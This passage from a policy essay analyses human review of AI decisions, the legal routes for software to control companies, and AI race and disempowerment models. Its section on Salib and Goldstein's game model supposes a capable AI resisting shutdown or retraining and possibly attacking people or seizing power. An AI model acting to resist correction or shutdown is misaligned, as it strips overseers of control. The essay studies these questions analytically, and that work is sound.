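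The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's credit scores automatically, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court held that the score itself was the decision, relying on a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked for real rather than formal authority. The ruling doesn't say what percentage counts as "almost all", so a bank that wants to prove its staff make the decisions would need to record how often they depart from the score.

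Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate most serious decisions if they inform the people affected, let them contest the result and offer human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For most decisions, a company now needs a human to review only the ones people contest. If people contest 5% of decisions and each review costs $20, the average cost is $1 per decision instead of $20. Part of the saving comes from wrong decisions that are never reviewed because the people affected don't realise they are wrong.

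### Decisions reserved for people

Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer's software may still approve claims by itself, so the insurer has to pay for human review only where a mistake could deprive a patient of care.

Illinois passed a broader rule for therapy in August 2025. AI may not conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may use AI for work such as scheduling and record-keeping, so the law allows limited AI services in a human-directed practice. The law is harder to apply to general chatbots, which many people use for emotional support without anyone calling it therapy.

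Professional licensing adds a personal penalty. In the United States, a licensed engineer has to sign the plans for many structures, and may sign only work done under her supervision. Engineers call signing unsupervised work "plan stamping", and licensing boards punish it. An engineer who signs an AI's bridge design without reading it risks her career, which is much more than an ordinary employee risks by clicking through approvals, and most of the money saved goes to her employer.

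Minimum-crew rules are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can count the people. Airlines in the United States and Europe must have at least two pilots in an airliner. If the second pilot costs $250 an hour, that adds less than $3 per passenger on a two-hour flight with 180 passengers, and no competing airline can avoid the expense. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which could be a step towards single-pilot flight. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show that flying this way in existing cockpits is as safe as current practice. One concern was that the pilot at the controls might fall asleep or become ill. In aviation, anyone who wants to remove a person must prove that it is safe, whereas a company can usually stop requiring human approval for office work without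 proving anything.

### Approval in name only

By 2023, many American states required a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. That year, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. According to former employees, doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

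Doctors spent about 100 hours on those refusals. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

Former executives told ProPublica that a properly reviewed refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, the company estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Reviewing each one for $200 would have cost $3.6 million, so the refusals were profitable only if doctors didn't really review them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

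Cigna's software was a simple matching program, but the problem is more general. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some insist that officials can overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that a nominal safeguard makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He wrote about public bodies, but firms have at least as much reason to save money on reviewers. Anthropic's test of command approvals also supports his argument.

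Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. American policy has largely taken the opposite approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

### Making firms really review

Companies often already collect the figures a regulator would need. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, and one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months, about 3,000 per working day. A limit of 100 cases a day would allow almost five minutes for each. Hindi (2025, in *Green*) quotes Green as saying that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the software without being penalised. If their employer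 judges them only by speed, they have a good reason not to overrule it, even though they have the authority.

A regulator can also check override rates. In the worked example, careful reviewers should overrule the software in about 1 in 100 cases. If a regulator finds no overrides in 300 randomly chosen records, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. Some companies might respond by having reviewers overrule the software at random, so the regulator should also plant cases with known errors.

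People can't enforce their rights without good records. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers deny having used an algorithm on the claims in dispute, and that patients struggle to prove otherwise. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed against Cigna in 2025 because the company itself required a doctor to evaluate medical need. Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides were still arranging to question witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A legal duty to log how long each reviewer spent on each case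 would make such disputes much quicker to settle.

Penalties also have to exceed what a firm saves by breaking the rule. Suppose the firm in the worked example sells 100,000 tasks a year at $300 each and saves $1.5 million by dropping review. The EU AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaking high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, while small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower. The European Union extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger companies in 2026. If the firm qualifies for it, the most it can be fined is 3% of its $30 million in sales, or $900,000, so breaking the rule would still be profitable even if it paid the full fine every year. Autonomous firms can reach large sales with few employees, which may help them qualify for the lower maximum.

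Illinois's penalty is a stronger deterrent because it applies to each violation. With a fine of $10,000 per violation, a firm that saves $15 per unreviewed case loses money if the state detects and fines more than one case in 667. European authorities can order a firm to stop using a system, which is a stronger power than fining it, but they would first have to discover that nobody was reviewing the system's work.

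### What mandates cost

A mandate makes firms pay for review even where it costs more than the harm it prevents. If the AI in the worked example errs on only 0.2% of tasks, review costs $25 per task and prevents $10 of harm. Requiring it makes people as a whole $15 worse off per task, and customers will probably pay most of that through higher prices. AI improves much faster than legislatures change laws, so a rule could be worthwhile when it passes and wasteful three years later.

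American laws requiring firemen on trains lasted long after diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, had replaced steam. Arkansas still required a fireman on many freight trains when the US Supreme Court upheld its laws in 1968. Supporters argued that the extra crew member made trains safer. A mandate can therefore preserve a human role for decades against strong commercial pressure, whether or not the role is still useful.

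Human decisions can also worsen results, as in the experiments on fake hotel reviews. Green warns that people may overrule algorithms that predict better than they do. California's rule limits this problem by requiring a human decision only for refusals. If a doctor wrongly overrules the software, the insurer usually just pays for unnecessary care.

Mandates can protect established firms as well. If documenting compliance costs $1 million a year, it adds 50 cents per task for a company that performs two million tasks a year, but $100 per task for one that performs 10,000. Licensed professions also benefit from rules that require their services. Pilots' unions, for example, campaign against single-pilot flight on safety grounds, but their members' jobs are also at stake.

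### How well the rules fit AI agents

Legal scholars disagree about whether the European rules can work for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 assumes that people can understand what a system is doing in real time and stop or reverse it, which they can rarely do with an agent. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and there may be no safe state to return to once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Effective oversight is also expensive and removes much of an agent's commercial value, which comes from working without supervision. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may describe its work so confidently that the reviewer trusts it too much.

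*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act already covers agents in principle, and that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. If authorities enforced this reading from December 2027, it would keep many new autonomous systems out of hiring and consumer credit, giving human-directed firms that use bounded services a large advantage there. But in early 2026 the AI Office, the EU body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

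Many commercial agents aren't high-risk under the Act. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices and triggers payments, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. A company could therefore move its accounts payable department from level 1, where people approve every payment, to level 4, where AI runs the treasury, without Article 14 applying.

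## Companies controlled by algorithms and the limits of AI legal capacity

When an AI runs a company's treasury, the company's owners still keep the profits and can switch the AI off. To compete as a firm in its own right, an AI would need legal capacity, which is the power to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would also need a bank account and a way to hire people for physical work. Software has almost none of these powers itself, but it can exercise most of them through a company it controls.

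| What a firm needs | Software alone | A company that software controls |
|---|---|---|
| To own property | No, because software is itself property | Yes |
| To make contracts | Only on behalf of a person or company | Yes |
| To hold a bank account | No | Yes, if the bank can identify a person in charge |
| To employ people | No | Yes, but a US employer number requires a named individual |
| To sue and be sued | No | Yes, through a lawyer |

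*How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that robots are property, so anyone a robot injures has to sue somebody else. An AI whose owner disappears doesn't become its own owner, because the law can reassign abandoned property. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) argues that systems that copy themselves and earn their own money complicate these rules, which depend on tracing who owned what.

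### Contracts made by software

Two firms' software can make a contract between them even if no person knew about it or read the terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every American state except New York, allows such contracts between "electronic agents". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects them, provided the law attributes the software's action to the person or company to be bound.

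The software is not a party to the contract. It is also not an agent in the usual legal sense, because agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting for countries to copy. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. Suppose an office of 12 people uses purchasing software that orders 10,000 printers. Under an optional article, the supplier can't rely on the order if the office could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier should have realised this. If the software had ordered 14 printers, the office would probably have to pay for them.

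In 2017, a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading firm's software to sell ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what its programmer had known when writing the software.

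Contract law therefore gives human-directed firms no advantage over autonomous ones. An autonomous firm can make a million contracts without human approval, but it must also honour the unfavourable ones.

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to give software the practical powers of a legal person in 2014, and defends it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company whose owners, called members, normally lose only what they invested if it fails. A private contract called an operating agreement governs how the LLC makes decisions. The method has four steps:

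1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

If the LLC sells online storage, for example, the program it now owns sets the prices, rents the servers and pays the bills. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but it needs some way to get a lawyer when somebody sues, because a company that fails to respond can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer at the start.

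In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies largely on the statutes' definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC once it has no members. He also argues that the statutes are written for companies run by members or managers.

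Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules allow a company to have no members for a period. That period is 180 days unless the operating agreement sets a different one, so Bayern thinks it could last indefinitely. Scherer thinks the law allows only a brief gap while someone finds a new member. Bayern's reading is closer to the statute's wording, although Scherer's seems closer to what legislators intended.

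The dispute may not matter much in practice, because Bayern also describes methods in which the LLC keeps some members. A founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Alternatively, an LLC can have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to always vote no, at most 980 can agree, and the program stays in charge. In a post for Oxford University's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with thousands of powerless members differs from one with none.

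A more ordinary obstacle to a company without owners is that its founder has to give it away. An investor who wants an 8% return on $1 million needs $80,000 of profit a year. A company with the same capital but no owners doesn't have to pay anyone that $80,000, so it could charge less than its rivals. But it can't raise money by selling shares, and must grow by borrowing or from its own earnings. Most people who want to make money from autonomous AI will therefore remain owners.

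### Governments that compete to charter companies

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that legislators would achieve very little by amending their statutes to prohibit companies without human controllers. A founder can register a company in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place of registration still governs the company's internal affairs. If New York required every LLC to have a human member, founders could register in another state and still sell to New Yorkers.

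Governments also have a financial reason to stay permissive. Company registrations, for example, provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. According to Reyes (2021), several American states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses run by code.

Requiring human managers for only some types of company has a similar weakness. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that American law requires natural persons to manage corporations but lets non-human legal persons manage other kinds of firm. It recommends allowing AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations, since corporations tend to matter more to the economy. But a founder who wants an AI manager can choose an LLC. Even the rule for corporations is easy to evade. LoPucki filed a tax report for a Delaware corporation that had no directors. The online form didn't require a director's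 name, and the state still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

LoPucki concludes that companies without human controllers are inevitable because they react faster, they don't lose knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully punish them. But a company with a human owner can have the first two advantages by letting AI run its operations. Only the third depends on having no human controller, and LoPucki himself says it is worth most to criminals. In lawful business, being impossible to punish may drive away customers who want someone to sue if the work is bad.

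The argument from competition between governments also applies less to licences than to charters. A state can't easily change how a company chartered elsewhere governs itself, but it can refuse to let that company lend money, sell insurance or practise medicine within its borders without a qualified person in charge. Companies without human controllers are therefore most likely to appear in unlicensed trades, such as selling software or renting out storage.

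LoPucki expected the United States to keep selling anonymous companies. When he wrote, a bill requiring companies to name the people who own or control them had an estimated 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a version in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement, which left most of the practice he criticised in place.

### Organisations run by code

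A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and money in code on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers. People who hold its tokens usually vote on what it does. Although most DAOs have automated their bookkeeping and payments and left judgement to people, they provide the best evidence of how courts treat organisations that claim to run themselves.

The first famous decentralised autonomous organisation, The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016 to invest in projects chosen by its token holders. Within weeks, an attacker used a flaw in the code to take roughly a third of the money. The code had worked as written, so the organisation had no means of its own to recover the loss. Although it was supposed to be governed only by code, the funds were returned because developers and users of Ethereum, the blockchain that hosted it, agreed to rewrite the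 record.

Many later DAOs are "unwrapped", meaning nobody has registered a company around them. Their founders sometimes expected this to put them beyond the reach of regulators and courts, but in three American cases it did not.

| Case | What happened | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ooki DAO | A court let a regulator deliver its lawsuit through the website's help chat box, and in 2023 ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 for running an illegal trading platform | The organisation, and two founders who settled separately |
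| bZx DAO | After thieves stole about $55 million, a judge ruled in 2023 that victims could pursue token holders as partners in a business | Founders and investors who held governance tokens |
| Lido DAO | A judge ruled in 2024 that a buyer who lost money on tokens could sue the DAO and three large investors as a partnership | The organisation and investors said to have helped run it |

The bZx and Lido rulings were preliminary, so neither judge decided that the members had to pay. Ooki lost by default because nobody appeared in court to defend it.

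These cases follow from an old rule in American law that people who run a business together for profit without registering it are usually general partners, each liable for all of the business's debts. Suppose an unwrapped DAO owes $5 million and has $1 million. A member who holds $1,000 of tokens and owns a house could face a claim for the missing $4 million. If the same business were an LLC, that member would normally lose only the $1,000. An unwrapped DAO therefore has a higher λ than an LLC, at least when victims can find a member with money.

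Wyoming offers two ways to avoid this. Under a 2021 statute, a DAO can register as an LLC and let code take part in managing it, but the members must be able to update the code. A 2024 statute created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It may run a business, but must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose.

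Neither statute makes an AI a legal person, though both could give an AI influence. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes students examining whether an AI could manage a Wyoming DAO or hold its own membership. An AI that controls enough tokens could already decide votes, no matter who legally owns the tokens. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, a forum post, calls this "legal personality by proxy".

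### Laws against AI personhood

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws passed in Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho's law also covers animals and features of the environment, so legislators were not thinking mainly about companies. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more relevant to business because it would also bar an AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

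The campaign continued in April 2026, when the Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American research and advocacy group, warned in a brief that AI personhood could protect AI companies from liability and give AI developers more political power. A developer could make its AI a separate legal person with too few assets to pay damages, but it can already attempt much the same thing with a thinly funded subsidiary. Refusing AI personhood therefore blocks one way of escaping liability, but developers can still try to use subsidiaries.

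These bans barely affect companies that AI controls. Under Bayern's method, the LLC is the legal person and the program is its property, so nobody has to recognise the program as a person. Ohio's proposed rule on managers would come closer to stopping this, but a founder could register the company in Wyoming instead.

### Banks, tax offices and crypto payments

In practice, banks and tax offices may restrict AI more than company law does. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company that opens an account, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company without members has no owners to name but must still name that individual. The US tax authority also requires a named person before it issues the number a company needs to employ staff.

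Such checks can be lax. LoPucki reports an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries for a company and a bank account without providing certified proof of identity. Seventeen offered to form the company. One set up a Nevada corporation whose papers didn't mention Sharman, and a large American bank opened an account for it after seeing a scan of a driver's licence with an old address. In a larger study by Sharman and colleagues, 22% of the firms they approached asked for no identity documents. Both studies are old, and many banks have since become stricter, but a founder can try many banks and needs only one with lax checks.

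Cryptocurrency lets an AI pay and receive money without a bank. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents hold their own digital wallets, which anyone can create without showing identification. Agents could also make payments too small for a card. Card processors often charge at least $0.30, which is 300 times the cost of a $0.001 data request. Two agents could trade without trusting each other by placing the payment in a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases the money when the seller proves it has done the work.

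Payment by smart contract should work well for a calculation that a computer can check, but badly for repairs to a leaking roof, because the contract can't detect whether the roof has been fixed. Somebody has to report that, which brings back the cost of checking and the possibility of fraud. Builders and landlords also mostly want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency usually ask for identification. Even in purely digital trade, an agent that uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, depends on their issuer. Large issuers can freeze tokens in a particular wallet, and a US law passed in 2025 requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to be able to do so. An AI can avoid that risk by using a currency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, but then its savings may lose a fifth of their value in a bad week.

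An AI that sells data to other AI systems could therefore do without a bank account, but one that runs a restaurant would need one. For businesses between these two cases, the easiest solution is to find a person who will open the account.

### The case for giving AI contract and property rights

Some scholars would give AI legal capacity directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this would make violent conflict between people and very capable AI less likely. They assume that such an AI has goals people don't share, so its owner wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI wants to prevent this. They model the conflict with illustrative payoffs.

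| | People attack the AI | People leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks people | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

A right not to be deleted might not solve the problem. People would still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. The AI would accept this only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would prefer it to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, both conditions can be met. But if the total is 3,999, giving the AI 1,000 leaves people with 2,999, so no division meets both. People could also withdraw the right later, and the AI would know this.

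Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. An AI could develop a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court would enforce the deal against either side. Such deals create new value, so neither side gains at the other's expense. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep dealing as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

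The result depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their main calculation and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if delay makes each deal worth slightly less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value. With a payoff of 3 per deal, the total exceeds 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% from one deal to the next. With one deal a day, trade remains the better choice if a year's delay reduces a deal's value by up to about 20%. With one deal a month, the limit is about 0.7%, and beyond it no number of deals is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals across the economy, which would make this condition much easier to meet.

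The AI must also keep wanting something that people can provide. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why it might. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300, because that half-hour is worth $500 to her. A very capable AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers for the same reason. But if it were short of energy, people would be using up what it needed most, and Salib and Goldstein admit that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

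Even with contract rights, the model has a second stable outcome in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions. They cite evidence that trade is associated with peace, including lower levels of religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. This evidence comes from groups of people, who can't copy themselves quickly as AI systems might. Salib and Goldstein recognise this difference and would deny AI any right to reproduce, improve itself or keep its activities private. They would also make its other rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and someone would have to verify that it met this condition.

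Their argument is about preventing violence, not about which firms survive. In ordinary markets, the same rights would let an AI compete without a human owner and use its profits to expand. Human-directed firms would benefit in one way, because an AI that owns property has something to lose in a lawsuit. But an AI that had just started trading would own little, so it would be judgment-proof.

### The owner who signs everything

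An entrepreneur who wants to run an autonomous firm can register an ordinary LLC with herself as the only member, give the software control of the company's account, and sign whatever the software proposes. She doesn't need Bayern's method, a DAO or new rights for AI to do this.

She then stays within all the legal limits. The LLC is the party to each contract. Because it has a member, Scherer's objection doesn't apply. The bank and the tax office have a real person's name and address. The bans in Idaho and Utah don't apply, because nobody has asked either state to treat the AI as a person. She also keeps the profits, which Bayern's founder gives up.

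If she spends an hour a week signing documents and values her time at $100 an hour, her signature costs $5,200 a year. For a firm that completes 100,000 tasks a year, that is about five cents a task, compared with $20 for the human review in the worked example. As with reviewers who approve in name only, the law ensures that a person is present but not that she is attentive.

Goldstein and Salib, with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, propose a new type of company that would make this arrangement official. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it, identifiable people would own it, and its actions would have legal effect only with a secure digital certificate. Someone harmed by an A-corp could therefore trace the action to its owners, who might be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.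 That would be an improvement on a chain of anonymous companies. But the owners wouldn't have to approve what the A-corp does, so it could compete with human-directed firms without paying for review.

Unlike Bayern's founder, the owner of an autonomous LLC can still rewrite the operating agreement or close the company whenever she likes. But if the company pays her $100,000 a year and she doesn't understand what it does, she is unlikely to notice that she ought to stop it, and she would lose that income if she stopped it.

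## Whether the conditions last without coordinated enforcement

A firm that saves money by having people review its AI's work will keep doing so whatever its rivals do. The outcome is harder to predict when all firms would be better off keeping review, but each would gain by dropping it while the others keep it. Review then lasts only if firms can rely on one another to keep it or somebody enforces it.

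### Two firms deciding whether to keep review

Suppose two competing firms both review their AI's work. As in the worked example, each bears a tenth of the loss, so a firm that drops its $25 review gains $15 a task. If only one firm drops review, its rival loses $10 a task in business. If both do, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and each ends up $5 a task worse off than when both reviewed, because customers trust the whole industry less.

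Now suppose a large customer won't buy from a firm without review while another supplier still has it. The only firm to drop review then loses $20 a task in sales, which turns its $15 gain into a $5 loss.

| What the two firms do | Firm's gain per task, no such customer | Firm's gain per task, with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | $0 | $0 |
| The firm drops it, the rival keeps it | $15 | −$5 |
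| The firm keeps it, the rival drops it | −$10 | −$10 |
| Both drop it | −$5 | −$5 |

Without the customer, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model, so both firms drop review and each loses $5. Adding the customer makes it a trust dilemma, in which each firm does best by keeping review if the other does. It is also stable for both firms to drop review, because the customer then has no reviewed supplier to turn to. With these numbers, a firm should keep review if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

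Firms in a prisoner's dilemma can still keep review if they expect to compete for years. Each could keep it until it catches the other without it, then drop it for good. A firm that drops review first gains $15 a task until its rival notices, then loses $5 a task from then on. If the firm values next month's money 1% less than this month's, dropping review first doesn't pay as long as the rival would notice within about 28 months. If it discounts by 5% a month, perhaps because its market is changing fast, the rival has to notice within about five and a half months.

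Whether firms keep human review without coordinated enforcement depends on whether a firm gains by dropping it alone and how soon its rivals would find out. The number of firms also matters, since one firm among 50 can do little to punish another for dropping review. If all the harm falls on outsiders and firms keep the savings, every firm gains when they all drop review, so none has a reason to restrain the others.

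Researchers disagree in the same way about competition between countries. Catalini and colleagues model it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country cares about its AI capability relative to its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses ground, so both cut safety efforts to the minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that treats the competition as a trust dilemma, because a race increases the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI. The two models differ on whether winning an unsafe race is better than not racing.

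### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

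Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level *s* is *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, teams choose full safety. The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 1.

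| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A higher *μ* makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Firms that rent the same AI model have few ways to get ahead except cutting corners, so their *μ* is low. But most markets have room for several winners, so losing is less damaging than in the race model.

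In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a race between AI developers needs regulating. Developers who skip safety precautions move *s* times as fast as those who take them, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, two developers do better when both take precautions than when both skip them, provided *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

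Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk is higher. Over two races, one against a safe opponent and one against an unsafe one, a safe developer earns half a prize, because it shares the first prize and gets nothing from the second race. An unsafe developer earns one and a half prizes, because it takes the whole first prize and shares the second. This threefold advantage raises the risk threshold to 1 − 1/(3*s*).

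If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off safe but end up unsafe by copying one another. Regulation helps them only in this range. If skipping safety makes them five times as fast, the range is 80% to 93%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could do harm below the lower threshold, but they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. An AI that mostly harms outsiders could need regulating at any of these risks.

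People don't always respond to risk as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe step. They were more likely to choose it when they were behind, and their odds of choosing it nearly doubled if their opponent had just chosen it. The last two results come from exploratory analysis, and the players weren't running companies. If managers behave similarly, one firm's decision to drop review could lead others to drop it too, even where review still pays.

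In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development without government help. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold their AI to the pace of safety research when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

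Firms gain from mutual restraint only if racing carries a substantial risk of disaster. Suppose racing makes two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would limit growth to 10%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms earn more by both holding back only if racing brings a yearly disaster risk of about 10% or more. They assume that the firms ignore everyone else's losses.

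They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* more information usually adds to the danger. The results differ because the teams in that paper's model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Firms that compete for years can respond, so openness is more likely to help them sustain restraint.

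The risk of a disaster that would harm every firm gives each one a reason to care how its rivals behave. Most business errors give no such reason, since a company loses nothing when a competitor pays the wrong invoice. Restraint without enforcement is therefore more plausible among a few leading AI developers than among thousands of firms that use their models.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

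Conditions that favour human review today can also weaken. As AI improves, it leaves fewer errors for people to catch. Firms that would save money without review can lobby against rules that require it. In the worked example, a firm with 100,000 tasks a year would gain $1.5 million annually from repeal, while most of the people whom repeal might harm don't know they are at risk.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such changes would reinforce each other across society. People influence economies, cultures and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. For example, about 60% of US national income goes to labour, so the economy has to keep workers alive and reasonably able. If AI can do the work, the influence that comes from being needed fades.

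Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose to companies that don't. Employers also face taxes and labour laws when they hire people but few equivalents when they use AI. Firms and workers who expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes AI even more attractive. As wages disappear, consumers have less money to influence what the economy produces.

Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies need educated, cooperative citizens less, as is already true of some oil-rich states. AI could also replace soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In culture, ideas that badly harmed their followers used to die out with them, but AI could keep spreading such ideas.

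These systems may not keep each other in check. If governments taxed AI and supported people who lost their wages, people would come to depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. Companies can also turn profits into political influence, as the tobacco industry did, and use that influence to make more profit. No AI has to disobey anyone for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

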